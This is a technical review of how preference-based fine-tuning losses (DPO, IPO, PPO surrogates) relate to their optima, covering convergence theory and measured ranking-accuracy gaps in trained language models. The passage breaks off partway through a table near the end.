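# Optimisation dynamics of preference-based fine-tuning: do models follow the training loss in practice?

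## What does a preference loss ask the optimiser to do?

Preference-based fine-tuning follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the internet and other sources. People, or sometimes other models, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then train the model to give answers more like the better ones. They do this with a loss, a single number that is lower the better the model fits the judgements. An algorithm called the optimiser changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) in small steps that should lower the loss. The loss sets only the direction of these steps. How far the weights move depends on the size and number of the steps, so the finished model may not resemble the one that would minimise the loss.

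A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. For example, a log-probability of −40 means a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. They call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

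### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later work took as standard. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, the models that preceded ChatGPT. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. Developers then freeze a copy of the resulting model. Preference training starts from this *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and discourages the model being trained from moving far from it.

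Next come the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which they broke up into pairs (a ranking of nine responses gives 36). Each pair has a *chosen* response $y_w$ and a *rejected* response $y_l$. To turn such pairs into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer one response to another with probability

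$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the split is 50:50. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the split.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to estimate $r$. Ouyang and colleagues took the supervised model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and trained the resulting network to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

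### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the developer wants a policy whose responses score highly. Pushing on the score alone would drive the policy towards odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's: it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself produces. The coefficient β works as an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, one more unit of divergence has to bring in at least 0.1 of reward to be worth having.

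Unusually for a training objective, this one has an exact solution on paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the proof, building on earlier work. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by an exponential of the reward, and normalise. At β = 0.1 a response with a reward advantage of 0.2 over another gains on it by a factor of about 7, and an advantage of 1 is worth a factor of 22,000. At β = 1 that same advantage of 1 is worth a factor of 2.7.

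The proof takes one substitution. Insert the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. A policy's shortfall in the objective is therefore exactly β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. With β at 0.1, a policy one unit of KL away from $\pi^*$ scores only 0.1 below the optimum, so a policy can score nearly optimally and still behave rather differently from $\pi^*$.

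Nobody can simply write $\pi^*$ down and use it, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Training has to find its way there.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim at the same optimum without a separate reward model. They turned the formula for $\pi^*$ around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

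Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x),$$

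averaged over the pairs. The quantity $m$ is the *margin*: β times the difference between how much the chosen response's log-probability has changed since the reference model ($\Delta_w$) and how much the rejected one's has ($\Delta_l$). The KL penalty no longer has a term of its own. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit, present only through the reference probabilities inside the margin.

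### What the optimiser does with a loss

The *gradient* of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. It tells the optimiser which way to nudge every weight so that the loss falls fastest, and it is valid only close to the current weights. For DPO the downhill direction on one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

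The bracketed term combines the direction that makes the chosen response more likely with the direction that makes the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start of training and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute less to the gradient.

One *step* is one change to the weights. The optimiser estimates the gradient for each step from a *batch*, a small random sample of the data, because using all the data would waste computation. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs by default, so an epoch over 170,000 pairs takes about 2,700 steps. The *learning rate* scales the size of each step. They raised it to 0.000001 during a warm-up over the first 150 steps.

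Most optimisers do not apply the raw gradient. The one that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam* keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient ($\hat m_t$) and one of its square ($\hat v_t$), and moves the weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where α is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If recent gradients agree, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about α. If they mostly cancel, the weight hardly moves. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most commonly used optimisers in deep learning.

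Kingma and Ba point out that Adam's learning rate α roughly caps how far a weight can move in one step, in all but extreme cases. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 2,700 steps can move a weight by about 0.003 at most, however steep the loss. They also show that rescaling the gradient leaves the step unchanged, so the β at the front of the DPO gradient has almost no effect under Adam. β acts through the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which determines how soon a pair stops contributing to the gradient.

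### One policy-gradient update

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The older method, which is still widely used, maximises the reward model's score with a *policy gradient*. For each update, the software samples responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy, and the reward model scores them. To apply the KL penalty, the software subtracts from each score β times the change in the response's log-probability relative to the reference model. It then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward for that prompt, to get the response's *advantage*. For example, if four responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the baseline is their average of 0.5, their advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The optimiser takes a step along the advantage-weighted average of the gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the first response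 more likely and the last two less likely. Because the step changes the policy, the next update needs new samples.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so it is wasteful to use each batch for only one step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed PPO, which takes several steps on each batch, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its loss is a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the true objective that is accurate only near the policy that produced the samples. The loss multiplies each advantage by the importance ratio, which is the probability under the updated policy divided by the probability at sampling time. PPO clips this ratio to remove the incentive for large changes, but clipping does not cap the changes themselves (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

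A falling DPO loss is informative because the pairs and the reference model stay fixed, so the loss at step 10 can be compared with the loss at step 1,000. The PPO surrogate can't be compared across batches in this way. At the start of each new batch, every ratio equals one and the surrogate is just the average advantage, which a good baseline keeps near zero however good the policy is. A few steps improve the surrogate a little, then the software discards the batch and the surrogate starts again from about zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, states that the basic policy-gradient loss has no more connection to performance after the first step on a batch, and that performance can collapse while the loss falls. Schulman and colleagues saw something similar on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where the untrained policy scored 0 and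 the best result 1, optimising the surrogate without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because of one task that went very badly.

For a policy gradient, then, the number to follow is the objective itself, average reward minus β times KL, measured on fresh samples.

### A worked example, and three senses of "following the loss"

In an example with one preference pair and β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −38, which makes the rejected one about seven times as likely. At the start, the policy matches the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −41 and −45, the chosen response has changed by −1 and the rejected one by −7, so the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 7) = 0.6 and the loss falls to −log σ(0.6), or 0.437.

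The loss has improved and the policy now ranks the pair correctly, but the chosen response has only 37% of the probability it started with. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The DPO loss does not penalise it, because the margin depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −36 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one would have given the same loss, with the chosen response 55 times as likely as it was at the start.

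Did the policy follow the loss? In the weakest sense, that *the loss falls*, it clearly did.

Whether *the loss nears its minimum* depends on where the minimum is, and that depends on how divided people are about the pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive what a perfectly optimised policy would do if a share $a$ of raters prefers the chosen response:

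$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 80% of raters prefer one response to the other, the loss averaged over raters is lowest at a margin of log 4, about 1.39, where it is 0.500.

| | Reference model | After training | Optimum at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 | 1.39 |
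| Loss, averaged over raters | 0.693 | 0.557 | 0.500 |
| Chosen relative to rejected | 0.14 times as likely | 55 times as likely | 142,000 times as likely |

Judged by the loss, training has covered 70% of the distance to the minimum. Judged by the margin it has covered 43%.

The most demanding sense is that *the model behaves as the minimum would*, and the policy is far from this, with a ratio of 55 against 142,000 at the minimum. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective also fixes the probability of every other response to the prompt, including those no labeller saw. It raises a response's probability if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, a kind of average over the reference model's responses, and lowers it otherwise. So the chosen response's drop from −40 to −41 is not necessarily an error. The optimum would also lower it if many other responses had much higher rewards, which cannot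 be determined from the pair alone.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy ranks a pair correctly. Chen and colleagues define *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. They prove that a DPO loss of 0.6 or less guarantees a correct ranking if the reference model already ranked the pair correctly. Without that condition, the guarantee doesn't hold. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 10 instead of 2, the same margin of 0.6 and the same loss of 0.437 would have left the rejected response still well ahead. Ranking accuracy also doesn't show what the policy will write when someone uses it. To assess the policy's own output, researchers usually report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer that output to another model's.

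### Missing the objective and having the wrong objective

A model can also perform poorly because the loss does not accurately describe what people want, even if training reaches the loss's minimum. More steps or a higher learning rate may help a policy that has stalled on the way to a good optimum, but will do further damage if the optimum is bad.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate the two faults for policy gradients. A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks as the true preferences would, affects whether maximising its score is a good idea. Its *reward variance*, how much its scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to give, affects whether the optimiser can make progress. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if its scores for those responses are close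 together.

Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse with a simpler loss that just raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This loss has no lower bound, because the rejected response can always become less likely. In one sample, the model's summary of a Reddit post was little more than the word "when" repeated, and an optimiser that had followed the loss less closely would have produced a better model.

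The objectives in real use have milder versions of the same fault. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy. Even a policy that reached the exact optimum would therefore be optimal only for an imperfect estimate of one group's preferences. The supervised stage of the same project shows that a loss can also be a poor guide to how people judge quality. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one epoch and then got worse, which is usually a sign to stop training, but the team trained for 16 epochs because human ratings kept going up.

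## Does the loss have a minimum that training could reach?

In the worked example, the DPO loss was lowest at a margin of 1.39 because one rater in five preferred the other response. Preference datasets rarely record such a split, since most hold one judgement per pair, or at most a few, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. With a single label, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m), which keeps falling towards zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it at any finite margin, so it has no minimum.

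### A minimum at infinity

| Margin | Loss | Gradient factor σ(−m) | Growth in the chosen-to-rejected ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 22,000 times |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁸ times |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 5 × 10²¹ times |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 3 × 10⁴³ times |

The gradient shrinks with the loss, so progress slows. If the gradients of the log-probabilities stay roughly the same size, plain gradient descent on one pair takes about 140 times as many steps to raise the margin from 5 to 10 as from 0 to 5. Adam slows much less because it divides out the size of the gradient, but it has no minimum to reach either.

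A whole dataset behaves like a single pair if the model can widen every margin at once. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own trainable parameter. For any β above zero, the chosen response is then infinitely more likely than the rejected one, relative to the reference model, at every global minimum. β affects how quickly the optimiser approaches these minima but not where they are. Real datasets are more complicated. For instance, conflicting labels on the same pair restore a finite minimum, because widening the margin for one label narrows it for the other. Still, Fisch and colleagues think the simple case is closer to practice than it looks, because each pair has few labels and models have many more weights than there are pairs.

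Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair on which 80% of people would prefer one response. If only one person is asked, the data will probably show a preference of 100%, which Bradley-Terry converts into an infinite reward gap. No finite β can outweigh an infinite gap, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response, however strong the KL penalty. They tested this on a toy problem with three possible responses and three labels (a beats b, b beats c, a beats c). After 18,000 Adam steps, DPO had converged to always giving response a at every penalty strength they tested. They suspect that the older method avoids this unintentionally, because a reward model trained on the same labels tends to underfit them, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

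A DPO run on single labels therefore has no minimum to reach. It stops when the budget of steps runs out, and the final size of the margins depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and β.

### Losses with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the log-odds scale that Bradley-Terry uses for rewards. On that scale, raising a response's chance of being preferred from 99% to 99.9% is worth slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability itself as the reward, which can't exceed 1. In the notation used so far, its loss on a pair is

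$$\Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The IPO loss reaches zero when the gap $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is a margin of 0.5 at any β. The policy in the worked example has a margin of 0.6, so the IPO gradient would reduce it.

β now does what its name as a penalty suggests. Take two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, with everyone preferring the first. IPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

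A finite target has its own problems. Chen and colleagues show that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly, because the target is a fixed distance from the reference model's log-probability gap. If the reference model puts the rejected response 10 higher in log-probability than the chosen one and β is 0.1, a policy with zero loss still puts it 5 higher, making it about 150 times as likely. Fisch and colleagues found that adding a label that agrees with the existing ones can reduce the separation between responses, though it ought to increase confidence in the ordering. Suppose the labels put $y_3$ above $y_2$ and $y_2$ above $y_1$, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. IPO then separates $y_3$ from $y_1$ by twice the target gap. Adding the label that $y_3$ beats $y_1$ reduces the separation to 1.33 times the target.

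Fisch and colleagues propose training a reward model first, then regressing the policy's margin on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which is always finite. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, varying how often the longer summary won in the training data. Their method beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, even though the reward model used to judge the results tended to score longer summaries higher. The difference was small on ordinary helpfulness data, where their best variant beat the supervised starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO. The lack of a finite minimum didn't ruin DPO in these experiments, probably because training stopped long before the margins became extreme.

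### What the pairs leave undetermined

Margins also don't determine the combined probability of the two responses. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses 1% each and all other responses 98% in total.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.489 |
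| Policy B | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 0.489 |

Policy A nearly always gives the chosen response and Policy B almost never does, but their losses are identical because both make the chosen response 100 times as likely as the rejected one. Driving the loss to its minimum doesn't guarantee that chosen responses are likely either. In the simple case that Fisch and colleagues analyse, a policy minimises the DPO loss if it drives the probability of every rejected response to zero and keeps that of every chosen response above zero. Such a policy can still put nearly all of its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

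IPO's loss doesn't always have a unique minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it does if the sampled pairs cover every response that the reference model could give. In their example with three possible responses, one of which never appears in a pair, any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of the other two minimises the loss, so there are infinitely many minima. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference model's ratio but lets each probability drift. Even with full coverage, the optimum depends on how the pairs were drawn. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives it explicitly as a function of the preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution.

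Only $\pi^*$ maximises the KL-penalised reward objective, because the penalty covers every response. $\pi^*$ also minimises the DPO loss if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the loss uses the true preference probabilities, but so do many other policies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a flat plateau, where changing the probabilities of responses outside the data does not change the loss.

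Which of these minima training approaches depends on how gradient steps change each response's probability. In a simplified analysis, a step raises a response's probability if people prefer it to its rivals more often than the policy's margins imply. The size of the change is proportional to how often the response appears in the data, so including good responses more often strengthens the signal, and a response that never appears gets no update. In a real language model, however, responses share weights, so an update on one can affect others. When Kim, Bai and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose noticeably. What happens to unseen responses therefore depends on how the network generalises, and the loss has no term for this.

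### Convex in the log-ratios, but not in the weights

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a worse one. The DPO loss is convex in the margin, and hence in the log-ratios $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ that make it up.

The loss would also be convex in the trainable parameters if each response had its own *logit*, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total. Both responses share the same total, so it cancels and leaves the difference between their logits. Wang (2025) shows this in *ADPO* for a family of losses that includes DPO, and adds that when labels express a degree of preference, such as 80%, the gradient reaches zero at a finite margin.

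A neural network instead multiplies many layers of weights together, so the loss is no longer convex in the weights. For example, let the margin be the product $w_1 w_2$ of two weights. At (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, whereas a convex loss could be at most 0.313 there. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so an optimiser that started exactly there would stay, even though the loss is lower towards either of the other points.

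Maximising reward is harder still. Concavity (convexity upside down) helps when looking for a maximum, but average reward is not concave even with one logit per response. With two responses that have rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is σ(z), an S-shaped curve where z is the gap between their logits. The curve is steepest in the middle, with a slope of 0.25, and almost flat at the ends. At z = −10, where the policy nearly always gives the worse response, the slope is 0.000045. The gradient of average reward is therefore close to its weakest when the policy has a pair badly wrong, which is when the DPO gradient on that pair is strongest.

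Adding the KL penalty doesn't make the objective concave in the logits. If there are finitely many responses and the reference model gives each one nonzero probability, the average reward and the KL divergence are both bounded for all logits. A bounded function can't be concave over all real inputs unless it is constant.

### How long a plateau can last

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example using a *bandit*, a decision problem with one situation and a fixed set of actions. Their bandit has four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy has only two trainable parameters. The starting policy takes the worst action 98% of the time and the best one less than once in a trillion.

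The example compares ordinary softmax policy gradient with *natural* policy gradient, using exact gradients and no KL penalty. In softmax policy gradient, each action's contribution to a step is multiplied by its current probability. Natural policy gradient corrects for the shape of the softmax, which removes that multiplication, and in this example its step is the same at every iteration. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.2 and approached the best reward of 9. The published plot shows 85 iterations of natural policy gradient and 8.5 million of softmax policy gradient, which crossed plateaus at average rewards of about 6, 7 and 8 before approaching 9.

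The two figures are the lengths of the plotted runs, so they don't measure how long each run took to reach the same accuracy. Equal learning rates also don't guarantee steps of equal size, and the starting point is extremely bad. But the mechanism is general. Razin and colleagues' proof that low reward variance slows training concerns another flat region of the same objective.

In theory, when each action has its own logit, the error of softmax policy gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so an error ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps. The natural gradient's error shrinks exponentially, so each tenfold improvement takes the same number of extra steps. Both guarantees can fail when actions share parameters. When Mei and colleagues swapped the features of two actions, softmax policy gradient got stuck at a reward of 8, while natural gradient still found 9. After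 a different swap, natural gradient got stuck and softmax policy gradient did not.

### Rates for DPO depend on how the pairs are sampled

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how many gradient steps DPO needs. They assume one logit per response, exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, a particular learning rate and a policy that starts at the reference model. Because their loss uses the true preference probabilities instead of single labels, its minimum is at finite margins, each equal to the reward gap between the two responses.

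If both responses in a pair come from a uniform distribution over all responses, the error in any margin after T steps is at most 0.588^T, or about 0.005 after ten steps. This is called *linear* convergence because the bound shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Shi and colleagues also prove, with a three-response example, that training with uniform sampling can't converge faster than linearly.

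Their own samplers achieve *quadratic* convergence: an error of 0.01 shrinks to the order of 0.0001 after one step and 0.00000001 after two. They mix uniform pairs with pairs that match a probably good response with a probably bad one. This works because the sigmoid flattens as the reward gap grows, so the same error in a margin gives a weaker gradient on a wide-gap pair (at a gap of 1, 79% of its value at a gap of 0). Sampling wide-gap pairs more often, by the same factor that the gradient weakens, cancels this effect, and each step then leaves only an error on the order of the previous error squared.

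One of these samplers needs the true rewards, which are unknown in practice, and the other uses the policy's own log-ratios instead. The quadratic rate applies only to exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the guarantee weakens to linear convergence, and only down to the level of the noise. A practical version beat ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a safety dataset, which supports the sampler but not the quadratic rate.

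### What on-policy data adds

In Shi and colleagues' framework, on-policy DPO and ordinary offline DPO both correspond to the uniform sampler, so on-policy data does not improve the convergence rate per gradient step. Yet many experiments have found that on-policy training does better. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead examine whether on-policy training needs fewer labelled pairs.

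Their analysis centres on *coverage*, which is how well the sampled responses vary in the ways that distinguish good policies from bad ones near the target $\pi^*$. They express it as a number C that is larger when coverage is worse. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates n pairs, an annotator labels them according to the true preferences, and the optimiser exactly minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs. If n is large enough relative to C, the new policy is closer to the target. Its samples then have better coverage, so the next batch of labels is more informative. The distance to the target shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on n.

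A method that uses only samples from the initial policy never gets this improvement, and in the worst case it needs at least on the order of C/ε² labelled pairs to come within a distance ε of the target. On-policy DPO needs on the order of R²/ε² or C log(R/ε) pairs, whichever is larger, where R limits how far the target can lie from the starting policy. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and remaining logarithms, the offline method needs a hundred million pairs and on-policy DPO needs a million. Both methods still need more pairs at the outset because the initial policy has poor coverage.

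The proof uses the original reference model throughout. Some iterative methods replace it with the latest policy after every round, which changes the optimum. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that if each round reaches its optimum, K rounds multiply the reward in the exponent of $\pi^*$ by K. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would end at the optimum for β = 0.01, and further rounds would collapse the policy onto the highest-reward response.

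### Assumptions that fail for language models

We can't use these rates to calculate how many training steps a language model would need. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses, so no model has a separate logit for each, and a uniformly sampled response would be gibberish. Training also uses small batches to compute gradients and Adam to rescale them, whereas the results for Shi's samplers and Mei's bandit are for plain update rules.

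Kim, Yun and colleagues replace separate logits with a policy that depends on a fixed list of features of each response, with one weight per feature. In that setting the DPO loss is strongly convex, and limiting the size of the weights guarantees a finite minimum even with single labels. They therefore conclude that the degenerate minima of Fisch and colleagues arise only for policies with a free parameter per response and no such limit. A language model has no separate parameters for each response, but its features change during training and standard DPO does not limit its weights, so these proofs establish neither an infinite nor a finite minimum for it. The assumption that the optimiser minimises the loss exactly in each round also fails, because developers stop after a set number of steps.

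Two further assumptions concern the labels. If another model supplies them, as is common in on-policy training, the policy can at best converge to that model's preferences. And if preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), no set of rewards can reproduce them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built a four-response example of this kind in which, at β = 0.1, DPO favoured a response that won one of its comparisons 99% of the time and lost the other two, while IPO favoured the response that beat the other three.

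## How close do trained models come to what the loss specifies?

The convergence proofs don't cover real language models, so researchers have also compared trained models with the optimum directly. In 2024 Chen and colleagues did this for open models, the newest from early that year, using ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs a model ranks correctly. The KL-penalised objective has a known optimum, so they could calculate the accuracy of a perfectly trained policy without training one.

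### The ranking accuracy of a perfect policy

If a share $a$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the optimum multiplies the reference model's chosen-to-rejected ratio by $\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$, as in the worked example. Let $c$ be the reference model's lead for the rejected response, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$. The unit is the *nat*, and a lead of 1 nat means that the rejected response is 2.7 times as likely. Taking logarithms shows that the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly if

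$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a} > c.$$

Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs that meet this condition the *idealised ranking accuracy*. It can be below 100% because even perfect training does not reverse a large enough lead for the rejected response.

To calculate it they needed to know how divided the raters were, so they used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which has four people's votes on each pair. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite reward gap, so they counted it as 99.9% agreement. They also didn't know which β the developers of every model had used, so they tried five values. The formula gives the largest lead that the optimum would reverse in each case:

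| β | Three of four raters agree | All four agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 691 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 69 nats |
| 1 | 1.1 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 5 | 0.22 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 10 | 0.11 nats | 0.69 nats |

### The gap measured in 2024

Chen and colleagues compared four models with this ideal, including Zephyr and Tulu 2, which were trained with DPO. For each model, the table gives the median ideal over the five values of β, with the range in brackets. The length-normalised columns use the average log-probability per token instead of the total.

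| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

The trained models fall 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median ideal ranking accuracy. Preference training also barely changed ranking accuracy. On the same pairs, Zephyr scored 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after, and Tulu 2 rose from 41.9% to 42.1%. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, scored 40.2%.

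Some of the ideal figures look too high. At β = 10 the optimum can reverse a lead of at most 0.69 nats, so its ranking accuracy should be only slightly above the reference model's. For Zephyr that would be a little over 41.5%, but the lowest published figure is 90%. Both figures could be right only if the reference model had misranked nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.69 nats. That is implausible for whole responses, though plausible for per-token averages, where the gaps are much smaller. The objection matters less at β = 0.1 or 0.01, the usual values in DPO experiments, because the optimum can then reverse leads of tens or hundreds of nats. Trained models therefore probably do fall well short of the ideal, but it is uncertain by how much.

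The comparison also can't isolate the optimiser's effect, because Chen and colleagues had no record of the training data for many of the models. A model that fitted its own training pairs perfectly could still rank unfamiliar pairs badly, and its low score would then reflect poor generalisation.

### A falling loss with few reversals

Chen and colleagues' training experiment avoids this problem because it measures accuracy on the training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. They first tuned the learning rate between 0.0000001 and 0.00001 and, for the two smaller models, β between 0.01 and 10. They then trained each model with three random seeds, running the smaller models for five epochs and Llama 2 for one.

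They then followed 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell and the margins grew steadily, except on pairs whose ranking changed from right to wrong. But when the loss on held-out data was lowest, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had switched to the correct order. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

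A short theorem explains how this can happen. In terms of $c$, the DPO loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + c\Big]\Big).$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the log-ratio inside the brackets is at least zero, which makes the margin at least βc. Since the loss falls as the margin grows, the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, and the required loss falls quickly as the reference model's error grows:

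| Lead for the rejected response | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
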